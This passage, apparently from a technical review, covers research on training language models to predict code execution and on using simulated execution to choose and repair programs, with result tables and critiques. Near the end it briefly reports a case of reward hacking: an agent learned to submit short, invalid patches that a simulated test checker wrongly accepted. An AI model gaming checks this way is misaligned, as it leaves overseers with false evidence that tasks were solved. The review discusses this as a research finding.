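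### Fine-tuning on execution traces

Researchers have also tested for transfer after supervised fine-tuning on execution traces, which involves no reward. *Do Code Semantics Help?* (2025) fine-tuned Gemma2-9B with traces in several formats, and also without traces and on code-generation data alone. CodeExecutor's format lists the variables after every line. The results below are percentages and come from fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

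| Fine-tuning data | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench | Repair, HumanEval | Repair, MBPP | Output prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.2 | 63.7 | 11.4 | 37.2 | 20.9 | 41.5 |
| Code generation only | 54.9 | 69.4 | 13.0 | 50.0 | 24.9 | 60.1 |
| Without traces | 48.2 | 66.9 | 8.3 | 31.7 | 29.9 | 56.4 |
| With concise traces | 50.0 | 66.9 | 9.1 | 35.4 | 33.1 | 51.2 |
| With CodeExecutor-style traces | 48.2 | 64.7 | 7.8 | 37.2 | 32.3 | 57.5 |

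Training on traces made no consistent difference to code generation. Concise traces raised the HumanEval score by three problems and left MBPP unchanged, while traces in CodeExecutor's format left HumanEval unchanged and lowered MBPP. Fine-tuning on code generation alone gave the best result on all three benchmarks. It also gave the best output prediction, even though the model saw no traces.

The results for repairing faulty programs look more promising. Both kinds of trace raised both repair scores, by between 2.4 and 5.5 points over fine-tuning without traces. This makes sense, since finding a bug often involves following what the program does. On HumanEval, however, the traces at best restored the score the model had before any fine-tuning.

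Other studies from 2025 also found limited or mixed benefits, according to a survey by Rahmani. In *What I cannot execute, I do not understand* (2025), models learned to write long and accurate traces, but their code generation improved little. Zhang and colleagues found that adding traced versions of human-written functions could even make a model worse, possibly because it learned how traces look rather than the logic behind them. Haque and colleagues found that the benefit for program repair varied. Jung and colleagues were the exception, raising a broad average by 1.8 points with traces rewritten as prose. None of these studies tested the effect of a reward, but they make it less likely that the weak transfer is peculiar to reinforcement learning.

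### Why so little reaches code generation

The simplest explanation is that reading and writing code are largely different skills. To write `f`, a model has to realise that it should pick out the digits, add them and check whether the sum is even, but it does not need to know that `total` is 10 after the loop has processed `"a7b3"`. CodeReasoner's scores fit this explanation well, since output prediction rose by 17.7 points and the code average did not change.

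The two skills probably overlap, because unit-test training improved output prediction on the 7-billion-parameter model. A model may also have learned to trace programs without using that ability when it writes them. The training doesn't encourage it to check a program it has just written, and a benchmark that scores only the final program can't show whether the model lacks the skill or doesn't use it. Examining the programs that these models get wrong would help. If most of the errors come from choosing the wrong method, better tracing could not have prevented them.

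Another possibility is that the model learned a way of answering that doesn't help it write programs. *HYBRID-GYM* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that the form of the answer can determine whether training transfers. Xie, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned coding agents, models that explore a software repository and edit its files, on tasks simpler than their target task. In one such task, the agent had to find the function that matched a description and write a comment there. Training on 500 examples raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's success at fixing real software issues from 1.8% to 12.8%. Training on 491 examples of issue fixing raised it to only 10.6%.

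Xie and colleagues then changed the task so that the agent gave its plan in a message instead of writing it into the file. The agent still had to find the same function, but the training then helped far less with fixing issues. In another experiment, the teacher's examples put reasoning and actions in separate turns. The student learned to reason without ever acting, and joining the turns solved the problem.

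Output prediction has a similar mismatch, since the model answers with a value and never writes a program. The comparison is limited, though, because the untrained agent was very poor at editing files and badly needed the practice, whereas Qwen2.5-Coder-7B can already write a Python function. Learning to answer in another format should not by itself stop it from writing one. The mismatch could explain why prediction training adds no practice at writing programs, but it doesn't show that better tracing would help if the formats matched.

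A shortage of training data is a less convincing explanation. CodeThinker used 9,142 examples and StepCodeReasoner about 36,000. These are small datasets for language models, but they improved output prediction considerably, so the models had a better skill to transfer. CodeI/O used about 3.5 million examples and did worse at code generation than either. This does not rule out a benefit from more data, because CodeI/O used supervised fine-tuning and many of its explanations contained errors. A better test would extend a single reinforcement learning run on prediction and measure code generation along the way.

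Forgetting could also hide a real benefit. Training changes weights that the model uses for other tasks, so a small loss elsewhere might cancel a small gain from better tracing. Such losses can be large. *Do Code Semantics Help?* reports that fine-tuning all of Gemma2-9B's weights on code-generation data lowered its LiveCodeBench score from 11.4% to 4.9%, even though the training task was writing code. Fine-tuning on the same data with LoRA raised the score from 11.4% to 13.0%.

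Reinforcement learning can cause forgetting too. In Jiang and colleagues' run with Llama-3.1-8B, the unit-test reward raised the LeetCode score from 12.8% to 21.1% but lowered the HumanEval score from 68.9% to 59.8%. The models trained on prediction with reinforcement learning show no losses of that size, so any benefit hidden by forgetting is probably small. If there is one, a model that first learned prediction should end up ahead of one that did not, once both are trained on code generation.

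## Training on output prediction before or alongside code generation

Training on prediction alone barely changes how well a model writes code, but prediction training might make training on code generation more effective. ExecVerify trains the model first on prediction and then on writing programs. CodeRL+, the method of Jiang and colleagues, mixes both tasks in the same batches. Either approach helps if the resulting model writes better code than one trained only with a unit-test reward.

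### Prediction first, then code

ExecVerify's second stage takes the model already trained on prediction and trains it to write solutions to contest-style programming problems. The reward is the fraction of unit tests each solution passes. Tang and colleagues also gave this training to the original Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and to the models they had trained on prediction with a final-answer reward. The table shows five of the nine scores from four benchmarks, and the average covers all nine. All figures are percentages.

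| Training | Average | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench, easy | LiveCodeBench, medium | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0 | 88.4 | 83.5 | 60.0 | 9.2 | 41.0 |
| Unit tests only | 53.9 | 87.2 | 85.3 | 64.4 | 13.5 | 49.3 |
| Final-answer prediction, then unit tests | 54.6 | 90.2 | 85.2 | 68.2 | 15.6 | 50.6 |
| Warm-up, final-answer prediction, then unit tests | 54.9 | 91.5 | 86.1 | 69.5 | 14.4 | 49.6 |
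| Warm-up, prediction with intermediate states, then unit tests | 57.1 | 90.9 | 89.4 | 74.5 | 18.4 | 49.4 |

Tang and colleagues report that the full sequence beats unit-test training alone by an average of 3.2 points. The difference is probably 3.7, because the nine scores for unit-test training average 53.5, not the reported 53.9. They also describe the gain as "up to 5.9 points", but 5.9% is the relative increase in the average. The largest gain on any one score is 10.1 points, on LiveCodeBench's easy problems. On the full BigCodeBench, the prediction stage added almost nothing to the improvement from unit-test training.

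Tang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a problem that asks for substrings in which at least one character appears often enough. The model trained on final answers wrote a program that required every character to appear often enough, while the ExecVerify model wrote the correct condition. This is weak evidence that tracing helped, because the first model seems to have misread the problem, and tracing its program line by line would not correct that.

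### What the extra stage contributes

The models with a prediction stage also had twice as much reinforcement learning as the one trained only on unit tests, because each stage lasted 500 steps. Two of them had also learned from QwQ-32B's explanations during the warm-up. Tang and colleagues report no run that gives the unit-test model another 500 steps, so their results can't show whether prediction helped more than extra practice at writing code would have.

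They report that the model with prediction training stayed ahead throughout the second stage, but the unit-test model might still have caught up if given twice the training. Another useful control would replace the prediction stage with equally long training on an unrelated subject. Cheng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on other subjects clearly improved HumanEval and MBPP scores, so some of the gain may have little to do with programs.

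This matters most for the smaller gains. Final-answer prediction added 0.7 points to the reported average, or 1.1 after correcting the baseline, and the warm-up added another 0.3. The teacher's explanations seem to contribute little to code generation, though they helped prediction a lot. But no run used questions about intermediate states without the warm-up, so the explanations may matter more in the full method.

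The last two rows of the table give a fairer comparison. Both models had the same warm-up and the same number of examples and steps, and only the reward in the prediction stage differed. Rewarding answers about intermediate states raised the average by 2.2 points and improved seven of the nine scores. However, the final-answer model may have been the earlier CodeReasoner model, in which case the training data also differed.

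Better output prediction does not explain this gain well. The warm-up and final-answer reward raised CRUXEval output prediction by 22.5 points but the code-generation average by only about one point. Adding questions about intermediate states then raised output prediction by 2.1 points and code generation by 2.2. Perhaps knowing which line runs next is more useful for writing code, since accuracy on next-line questions had risen by more than 20 points. Applying the second stage to the models rewarded for only one type of question would test this. The gain could also be due to chance, because the paper gives only one result for each configuration.

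### Turning failed programs into prediction tasks

CodeRL+ needs no teacher and no separate set of programs to predict. Jiang and colleagues take the programs from the model's own failed attempts at writing code:

1. The model writes eight programs for each coding problem. A program earns 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise.
2. A script selects failed programs that ran normally but gave a wrong output. It discards those that crashed, because they have no complete execution to predict.
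3. While running the tests, the script also records the last value assigned to each variable. It keeps only simple types such as numbers and strings, which are easy to compare.
4. A later batch includes the failed program as a prediction task. The model receives the code, the input and the variable names, and has to give each variable's final value.
5. The model makes eight attempts, and each earns the fraction of values it gets right. Three correct values out of four earn 0.75.
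6. GRPO compares programs with other programs for the same problem, and predictions with other predictions for the same task. Both kinds of advantage update the same model.

Prediction tasks make up 0.4 of a batch once enough failures have accumulated. The first batches contain only coding problems.

Suppose the model tries to write `f` but puts `total = int(c)` on line 5 instead of `total += int(c)`. On `"a7b3"`, the program overwrites 7 with 3 and returns `False`, so it fails the test. In the prediction task, the model has to give the final values of `s`, `c` and `total`, which are `"a7b3"`, `"3"` and 3. To get the full reward, it has to trace the code as written. If it assumes the program adds up the digits, it will give 10 for `total` and get only two thirds of the reward.

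The task also rewards lucky guesses less, since a response that reaches the right output through a wrong `total` loses credit. Responses can easily earn credit for `s`, which never changes, but credit that every response earns does not affect GRPO's advantages.

### Results and ablations

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B for up to 1,000 steps with the unit-test reward alone and with CodeRL+. The figures are percentages.

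| Benchmark | Untrained | Unit tests only | CodeRL+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 88.4 | 87.2 | 90.9 |
| LeetCode | 50.6 | 60.0 | 63.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 34.3 | 35.4 | 36.9 |
| Average of these three | 57.8 | 60.9 | 63.7 |
| MBPP | 70.7 | 72.1 | 76.2 |
| LiveBench | 46.4 | 46.9 | 50.6 |
| Output prediction | 60.8 | 66.0 | 85.0 |
| Test output prediction | 48.8 | 48.4 | 53.2 |

CodeRL+ scored 2.8 points higher than unit-test training on the main average. It solved only six more HumanEval problems, but it improved on all five code-generation benchmarks, which would be less likely if prediction tasks had no effect. On output prediction, it scored 19 points higher than unit-test training and also outscored every model in the comparison trained only on prediction.

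The paper shows one program in which tracing could plausibly have helped. The task is to count the black cells in each two-by-two block of a grid. The model trained on unit tests wrote a loop whose range was one step too long, so it counted some cells in blocks they don't belong to. The CodeRL+ model wrote the correct range. Tracing the loop for a single cell would reveal the error. The researchers chose this example, so it may not be typical.

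They also tested three changes to the method, and each lowered performance:

- **Using correct programs as well as failed ones.** The model earned high prediction rewards during training, which suggests that many of the tasks were too easy.
- **Preparing the prediction tasks before training.** These tasks came from the coding data and did not change as the model improved.
- **Asking only about inputs and outputs.** This removed the questions about variables and hurt all three kinds of task: code generation, output prediction and test output prediction.

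The first result suggests that failed programs are useful because a model cannot predict their output correctly just by recognising what they are meant to do. The second is harder to interpret because, if the prepared programs were mostly correct solutions, that run changed both the age of the programs and how many of them worked. The third supports ExecVerify's finding that intermediate values help more than final answers alone. The paper presents these results mainly as charts with one run each, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effects than for their size.

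### Whether CodeRL+ had more training

Jiang and colleagues match the two runs by number of steps, which is a fairer comparison than ExecVerify's. How strongly the result supports prediction training depends on how they filled each batch of 128 prompts. If prediction tasks replaced coding problems, CodeRL+ trained on about 77 coding problems per step, compared with 128 in the other run. It would then have learned to write better code from 40% fewer coding attempts, which would be strong evidence that prediction helps.

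But the paper also describes equal steps as equal training data and says that the method needs extra computation. Both statements would fit a design that adds prediction tasks to a full batch of coding problems. The prediction tasks would then have to increase the number of rollouts by two thirds to make up 0.4 of the combined batch. The description of a mixed batch favours the first reading, but the number of rollouts or the computing time would show which reading is correct.

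Under either reading, the training curves show no sign that the unit-test run was catching up, since CodeRL+'s lead grew in the later steps. Comparing the two papers also suggests that extra unit-test training helps little, at least on HumanEval. Both groups started from the same model and used the same collection of coding problems, and both models scored 87.2% after unit-test training alone, although Jiang and colleagues trained for twice as many steps. This is only a hint, because their reward was also different and HumanEval leaves little room for improvement.

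### Other models and algorithms

The gains look much larger in other configurations. The scores below are averages over HumanEval, LeetCode and LiveCodeBench. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is GRPO's predecessor, and REINFORCE++ is another alternative to GRPO.

| Model and algorithm | Untrained | Unit tests only | With prediction tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, GRPO | 57.8 | 60.9 | 63.7 |
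| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, PPO | 57.8 | 54.3 | 61.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, REINFORCE++ | 57.8 | 56.2 | 63.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GRPO | 30.9 | 30.9 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, GRPO | 33.5 | 33.5 | 43.4 |

In the last four rows, unit-test training lowered the average or failed to improve it, so the large gains are partly gains over training runs that went badly. Jiang and colleagues did not tune the settings for each run because a single run takes about three days. Better settings might have improved the unit-test results and reduced the gap.

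The Llama model's code-generation average rose by 11.2 points, but its output prediction score ended at 40.9%, almost exactly where it began. Unit-test training alone had lowered that score sharply, so in this case the prediction tasks may have helped mainly by keeping the training stable, rather than by teaching the model to follow programs better.

One possible reason is that prediction tasks can update the model when coding problems don't. When all eight programs for a problem fail, CodeRL+ can still turn those failures into prediction tasks, where partial credit usually separates better attempts from worse ones. Weaker models fail more often, so they should benefit more. Mixing in a task that gives partial credit but is unrelated to code would show whether the content of the prediction tasks matters or only the more frequent updates.

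### Looking inside the model

Jiang and colleagues used linear probes to test whether the training changed how the model represents programs. A linear probe is a simple regression model trained to predict a quantity from a network's internal activations.

Each language model wrote solutions to HumanEval problems. The researchers ran these programs and recorded the final values of their numeric variables. They then fed each program back to the model that wrote it and collected the activations at the last mention of each variable. For each layer, they trained a separate probe to predict a variable's final value from these activations. The probes had lower error on the CodeRL+ model than on the untrained and unit-test models in every layer, especially the middle ones.

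This fits the idea that the model had learned more about what programs do, but the evidence is limited. The researchers scaled the values for each problem to run from −1 to 1, and the mean squared errors were roughly 0.45 to 0.60, or a typical error of about 0.7. A linear probe therefore could not recover the values accurately from any of the models.

Each probe also worked on programs written by its own model. If CodeRL+ wrote programs with more predictable values, its probes would do better even if its representations were no better. Giving all three models the same programs would remove this problem. Even a better representation would not show that the model uses the information when it writes code, since CodeRL+ had trained it to report these values.

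### How the two designs differ

ExecVerify and CodeRL+ differ in more than the order of training:

| | ExecVerify | CodeRL+ |
|---|---|---|
| Programs to predict | Fixed set of synthetic functions | The model's own failed programs |
| Questions | Output and up to ten intermediate steps | Final value of each variable |
| Prediction reward | Half for the output, half for the share of steps | Share of variables |
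| Coding reward | Share of tests passed | 1 only if every test passes |
| Help from a stronger model | Synthetic programs and warm-up explanations | None |

A fixed set of programs lets developers choose which parts of Python to cover and check the difficulty in advance. The model's own failed programs change as it learns and resemble the programs it will write later. They are less suitable for very weak models, whose programs may often crash, and they become scarce once a model solves most of its training problems.

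Asking a model for final values requires a shorter answer than asking for a full trace, because a loop that runs 1,000 times still leaves only one final value for `total`. But the model can get the final values right despite making mistakes along the way, some of which ExecVerify's questions would catch.

Neither paper isolates the effect of partial credit. CodeRL+'s input-output version removes both partial credit and the questions about variables. A cleaner test would keep those questions and reward the model only when it gets all the variables right.

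Failed programs can also be used to train a model to repair code. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026) gives the model its failing code with feedback from the run and trains it to produce a working solution. It leaves out the simpler task of judging whether a program is correct, because one-word answers differ so much from full programs. CodeRL+ also trains on answers much shorter than programs, yet its code generation improved, so short answers do not always hurt code generation.

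### Experiments that found little or no gain

Other experiments suggest that combining the tasks does not necessarily improve code generation. Maimon and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen2.5-7B on 65 billion tokens of reasoning and instruction data, with and without explanations of program execution, keeping the training budgets equal. The explanations raised the CRUXEval output prediction score from 48.5% to 75.5%. Code generation scores barely changed, with MBPP going from 63.4% to 63.2%, HumanEval+ from 65.2% to 65.9% and LiveCodeBench from 41.4% to 41.3%. The pattern was the same for a 3-billion-parameter model.

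This is good evidence that a large improvement in prediction can leave code generation unchanged even when the model trains on both. The explanations did replace other data without lowering coding scores, so the result is not entirely negative. The experiment also used no reinforcement learning, so it doesn't directly contradict CodeRL+.

In their reinforcement learning runs with CWM, a version trained only on solving contest problems wrote programs that passed all the tests 60.8% of the time. A version also trained on output prediction and on repairing its programs passed 57.8% of the time on its first attempts. This version also predicted outputs less accurately than one trained only on prediction. The first-attempt comparison doesn't isolate the effect of prediction training, because the second version could also earn reward by fixing a program later, which made a correct first attempt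 less important.

*ASTOR* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) trained models on four tasks: predicting inputs and outputs, generating code, writing unit tests, and writing commit messages. It measured code generation on 135 difficult Python exercises. All runs lasted 400 steps with the same batch size. The figures for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B are percentages.

| Training | Code generation | CRUXEval outputs |
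|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4 | 41.0 |
| Prediction only | 31.1 | 53.5 |
| Code generation only | 40.7 | 52.2 |
| Commit messages only | 19.3 | 50.8 |
| Four tasks, mixed equally | 32.6 | 54.0 |
| Four tasks, one after another | 28.1 | 52.5 |
| Four tasks, ASTOR's adaptive mixture | 41.5 | 56.4 |

The model trained on an equal mix of tasks scored 8.1 points lower on code generation, a difference of 11 exercises, than the model trained on code generation alone. But only a quarter of the mixed run's prompts were for writing code, and its penalty for drifting from the original model was a compromise between tasks. With the stronger penalty that Chen and colleagues use for code generation, the mixed model scored 37.0%, which narrows the gap to five exercises.

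The sequential run is even weaker evidence about the effect of learning prediction first, because later stages may have undone earlier progress. After code generation, the model trained on unit tests and then commit messages, and training on commit messages alone had lowered the code generation score below that of the untrained model.

ASTOR's adaptive mixture spends more time on tasks that the model can still learn from and whose updates are compatible with those from other tasks. It also adjusts the drift penalty for each task. The resulting model solved one more exercise than the model trained on code generation alone, so a careful schedule can avoid the loss seen with an equal mixture. On Qwen3-8B the pattern was similar: 50.4% for code generation alone, 47.4% for the equal mixture and 51.1% for ASTOR. No run combined only output prediction and code generation, which would be the relevant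 test here.

The model trained only on output prediction solved nine more exercises than the untrained model, which looks like an exception to the weak transfer in earlier experiments. Learning the answer format may explain part of this gain, because half of every reward was for putting reasoning and an answer in the required tags. Training on writing commit messages, which is unlikely to teach a model to execute code, also raised output prediction by 9.8 points, almost as much as the 12.5 points from training on prediction itself.

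### From single programs to repositories

ExecVerify and CodeRL+ both test models on short, self-contained programs. Fixing an issue in a real repository also involves finding the right files, understanding how they interact and making several edits. Xie and colleagues found that training on self-contained coding problems transferred poorly to this kind of work and helped less than training agents to write documentation inside a repository. A gain of a few points on HumanEval or LeetCode may therefore not carry over. Tang and colleagues leave larger projects to future work, as do Maimon and colleagues.

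Researchers have begun to study related ideas in coding agents. *ANTE* (2026) studies agents that anticipate the result of an action before executing it, and *Software World Models* (2026) studies how much predicting consequences helps an agent make decisions. An agent's action might be a command or an edit that affects many files, so predicting its result is a broader task than predicting what one function returns. *Software World Models* also reports its main agent results across several training seeds, the random starting points of a run. Repeating the ExecVerify and CodeRL+ comparisons with several seeds would show whether their gains of two or three points exceed the normal variation between runs.

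## Using predicted outputs to choose and repair programs

A model can also use its predictions while solving a problem. Programming contest problems usually come with one to four public tests, each giving an input and the expected output. After writing a program, the model can predict the program's output on each test instead of running it, and compare the prediction with the expected output. Maimon and colleagues trained models to use this simulated execution to choose among several programs and to repair a single one.

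### Training a model to simulate its own programs

The training data started as traces of about 30 million Python functions and 35,000 contest solutions. Qwen3-32B rewrote the traces as prose, and the researchers discarded any explanation that ended with the wrong output, leaving about 80 million explanations of functions and 115,000 of contest solutions. Like CodeReasoner's filter, this check can miss wrong steps. One published example describes a value as "incrementally adding 1" when it stays at 1 throughout.

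To create the reinforcement learning data, CWM and Qwen2.5-7B wrote solutions to about 12,200 contest problems. The researchers kept up to four correct solutions from each model per problem and paired them with the public tests, which gave about 143,000 examples of code, input and output. The reward was +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one.

Training only on correct programs is questionable, because a simulator is most useful for detecting wrong ones. It also lets a model guess an output from what the code is meant to do. CodeRL+ avoids this by using failed programs. The prompts here left out the problem statement, though, which makes such guessing harder.

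The test programs were unfiltered model-written solutions, both right and wrong, to 287 contest problems from LiveCodeBench and 282 from CodeContests (the set called DMC). The table gives percent accuracy after reinforcement learning for models whose earlier fine-tuning did or did not include prose explanations.

| Model | LiveCodeBench, without and with explanations | DMC, without and with explanations |
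|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57.1, 66.4 | 45.9, 59.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.7, 79.7 | 71.8, 77.3 |

The explanations helped the smaller model more. Reinforcement learning raised CWM's accuracy on the LiveCodeBench programs from 30.3% to 89.6%.

To check its own work, a model has to both write programs and simulate them. CWM correctly predicted 85.0% of the outputs of its own DMC solutions when trained only on prediction, and 80.2% when trained on both tasks. The official CWM, which Meta trained on traces but not with this reward, scored 57.7%. Only 15% of the prompts in the combined run asked for a prediction, so its lower score doesn't necessarily mean that the two tasks conflict.

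### Choosing among several programs

The simplest use of these predictions is to write several programs and submit the one that seems to pass the most public tests. If $S$ is the set of programs, $x_t$ and $y_t$ are the input and expected output of test $t$, and $\hat{y}(s, x_t)$ is the output the model predicts for program $s$, the choice is

$$\underset{s \in S}{\arg\max} \sum_t \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}(s, x_t) = y_t\big]$$

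The bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Ties are broken at random.

Suppose the problem is to write the even-digit-sum function `f`. The model writes four programs and simulates each on three public tests:

| Program | `"a7b3"`, expected `True` | `"12"`, expected `False` | `"4"`, expected `True` | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds all the digits | `True` | `False` | `True` | 3 |
| Adds only the last two digits | `True` | `False` | `True` | 3 |
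| Keeps only the last digit | `False` | `True` | `True` | 1 |
| Counts the digits | `True` | `True` | `False` | 1 |

The predictions rule out the last two programs and leave a tie between the first two. Running the programs would give the same tie, which only another test, such as `"111"`, can break. If the model wrongly predicts `True` for the correct first program on `"12"`, that program passes only two tests and loses to the second. Without the second program, the mistake would do no harm, because two passes would still beat one. Selection can therefore tolerate some wrong predictions, but a single one can make it fail when a wrong program is nearly right.

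Maimon and colleagues report that this method beats a single attempt by 2 to 8 points, though they give the largest gain as 5.5 in their introduction. It also beats submitting the shortest response, which needs no simulation. With CWM, the method does nearly as well as running the public tests. The gap is larger for Qwen2.5-7B, but it narrows when a separate copy of the model, trained only on prediction, does the simulation.

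The public tests help even though the model has already seen them in the problem statement, because models often submit programs that fail them. On DMC, a single program from a version of CWM trained on contest problems passed all the public tests 73.4% of the time, while at least one of ten programs did so for 87.6% of problems. When the researchers removed the tests from the problem statement, the model's programs got worse, but choosing among them by simulation recovered much of the loss.

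The simulator can also be a different model from the one that wrote the code. CWM correctly predicted 86.1% of outputs for programs written by Qwen3-32B, and choosing among those programs based on its predictions worked almost as well as running them.

A model can also learn to pick the right program without predicted outputs or tests. Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026), in *Aletheia*, trained models with a reward for identifying the one correct program among two to five candidates. Random guessing would succeed about 32% of the time. Their best 14-billion-parameter model chose correctly 88.0% of the time when the wrong programs passed at most half of their tests, but only 66.8% when they passed 70% to 90%. Near misses are therefore a problem for this method too. In real use, every candidate may also be wrong. A model trained to pick the correct program will still pick one of them, whereas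 predicted outputs can reveal the problem when every program appears to fail a test.

### Repairing a program

Simulated execution can also tell a model that its program needs fixing. Maimon and colleagues' repair loop works as follows.

1. **Solve.** The model reads the problem and writes a program.
2. **Simulate.** In a separate prompt for each public test, the model sees only the program and the input, and predicts the output.
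3. **Submit or fix.** A new prompt shows the problem, the program, and the input, expected output and predicted output for each test. The model either submits the program or writes a new one.
4. **Repeat.** A new program goes back to step 2, up to a limit of ten programs.

The separate prompts matter because a model that could see the expected output while simulating might copy it. During training, the model received real outputs as feedback, because early predictions could have been so unreliable that it learned to ignore them. Predicted outputs replaced the real ones only at inference.

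In one published example, the task is to decide whether typing one string could produce another if the typist may press Backspace in place of any letter. The model's program tried Backspace only when there was something to delete, so it missed the option of pressing Backspace on an empty line, which skips a letter and leaves the line empty. The model predicted that its program would print `NO` in every case, although the expected answers included two `YES`es. It then found the omission, removed the faulty condition, simulated the new program and submitted it.

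The next table compares the loop with a version of CWM trained only to solve contest problems in a single attempt. "All tests" is pass@1 on the full test set, including hidden tests, and the figures are percentages.

| Method | DMC, all tests | DMC, public tests | LiveCodeBench, all tests | LiveCodeBench, public tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loop | 60.8 | 74.7 | 61.0 | 82.9 |
| Loop with simulated outputs | 63.2 | 82.5 | 62.3 | 87.1 |
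| Loop with real outputs | 65.3 | 86.1 | 63.8 | 88.5 |

Simulation provides about half the benefit of real execution. The gain is small, equivalent to about seven of the 282 DMC problems and four of the 287 LiveCodeBench problems.

On DMC, the model's first programs passed 57.8% of the time, and the loop raised this by 5.4 points. It turned a wrong program into a right one in 10.4% of cases, repairing about a quarter of the wrong programs, and did the reverse in 5.0%, breaking about 9% of the right ones.

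When only the public tests were counted, the loop repaired 17.0% of cases and broke 1.2%. Many repairs therefore passed the public tests without solving the problem. More accurate simulation would not fix this, because even when the loop used real outputs, the final programs passed the public tests far more often than the hidden ones.

Choosing the best of ten programs scored higher than repairing one program up to nine times. Maimon and colleagues suggest that the model keeps patching its first approach when it should try another. However, the repair loop uses less compute because it stops after 3.33 programs on average. With a limit of three programs, the loop scored 61.5% on DMC, only 0.7 points above the model without a loop.

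The loop also depends on training. When the researchers ran it with models they had not trained for it, pass@1 fell by 10.6 points on DMC and 20.1 on LiveCodeBench for Qwen3-32B, and by 4.8 and 7.4 points for the official CWM. They observed that these models predicted outputs poorly and did not use the feedback.

Poor predictions can make many correct programs appear to fail their tests. If a model predicts 57.7% of outputs correctly, as the official CWM did on its own DMC solutions, and its errors are independent, a correct program with two public tests will appear to fail at least one of them 67% of the time. At 80.2% accuracy, this falls to 36%. The true rates are probably lower, because prediction errors tend to cluster on difficult programs, but even a trained model has to recognise many false alarms.

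### The case for running the code

Maimon and colleagues show that simulated execution can work, but they test it on contest problems, where there is little practical reason to simulate a program instead of running it. The program is a single file, the public tests are small, and an interpreter usually gives the exact output in a fraction of a second. Simulating ten programs on three tests takes 30 responses from a language model, and the results are less accurate. Maimon and colleagues also note that models struggle to simulate heavy calculations, such as multiplying large numbers.

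Simulation makes more sense when a run takes a long time. Maimon and colleagues give the example of MLE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning projects in which one run can take nine hours. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models predict which of two machine-learning solutions would perform better. The models were right only 61.5% of the time, even with a report on the data. But a weak predictor can still save a lot of time if real runs catch its mistakes. An agent that used such predictions to decide what to run, then checked its choices with real runs, reached its results six times faster than agents that relied on execution alone and scored 6% higher.

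Another reason to simulate execution is that much code cannot run until someone sets up an environment with its dependencies. *SWE-World* (Sun, Song et al., 2026) replaces this environment with language models, though ordinary software still handles reading and editing files. When an agent issues a command that would run code, one model predicts what the terminal would print, and another predicts the results of the final tests.

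The agent MiniMax-M2.1 fixed 68.4% of the 500 real software issues in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified with real feedback, and 60.2% with the best simulated feedback. Simulation did better as a source of training data. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B reached 52.2% after fine-tuning on 5,700 recordings of agents working in the simulator, compared with 51.4% for the same number of recordings from real environments.

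Sun and colleagues also used predicted test results to choose among eight patches, which raised their final model's success rate from 55.0% to 68.2%. However, according to the appendix, the simulators are given the reference fix, and the model that predicts test results is also given the hidden tests. That is reasonable in training, where the fix is already known, but an agent working on a new bug has neither the fix nor the tests. The gain from choosing is therefore not evidence of what simulated tests could achieve in practice, and the 60.2% may also be too optimistic.

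Simulated tests bring back the problem of checkers that accept wrong answers. In one training run, a model predicted the test results without reasoning first. The agent learned to submit short, invalid patches that this model wrongly accepted.

### How much agents gain from running code

Real execution may help coding agents less than its wide use suggests. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 SWE-bench issues, with and without permission to run the project's tests and scripts. Without permission, the commercial agents Claude Code and Codex resolved on average only 1.25 percentage points fewer issues. Claude Code also used 56% to 62% fewer tokens and took roughly half the time.

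If real feedback adds so little, predicted feedback can hardly add more. Lin and colleagues also looked at issues that an agent failed to resolve whether or not it could run code. Among the failures where the agent had tested its patch, its own tests passed at least once in 81% of cases for Claude Code and 100% for Codex. These agents needed better tests, and perfectly predicting the outputs of their existing ones would not have helped.

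Execution may still help, despite the small average difference. Claude Code did 4 points worse on 100 issues under a stricter ban that blocked the test commands themselves, and samples of this size are too small to rule out a modest benefit. The agents could also still run short Python snippets that did not depend on the project.

Together, the two experiments on software issues suggest that wrong feedback could be worse than none. The score of Sun and colleagues' *SWE-World* agent fell by 8.2 points when simulated feedback replaced real feedback, while the commercial agents' scores fell by about one point when most execution was removed. The agents and conditions differed too much for a firm conclusion, but running the *SWE-World* agent with no execution feedback would test this directly.

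Agents can also judge a patch by reading the repository, without predicting what a run would print. *Dockerless* (2026) has several agents search the code for evidence that a patch is correct. Training a coding agent on these verdicts worked about as well as training it with real environments. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026) has agents decide whether two patches would produce the same test results, and requires them to justify each claim about the code. In one case from Django, a web framework, an agent using ordinary reasoning assumed that `format()` was Python's built-in function. Tracing the definition showed that it was a different function with the same name, which would make one patch crash. A model simulating that patch could make the same mistake if it saw only the edited lines.

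These methods don't need an environment for running code, but *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) warns that judging patches without running them can be less reliable and may depend on superficial features such as coding style.

Simulation has benefits besides saving resources. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) argues that its main advantages are scale and control. The paper's models simulate terminals, software projects and other environments, and developers can tell them to produce rare problems, such as a disk that fills up halfway through an installation. The paper reports that agents trained with such simulations outperformed agents trained only in real environments. This supports using simulation in training more strongly than it supports using it to check a program that could easily be run.

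### Learning when to use a prediction

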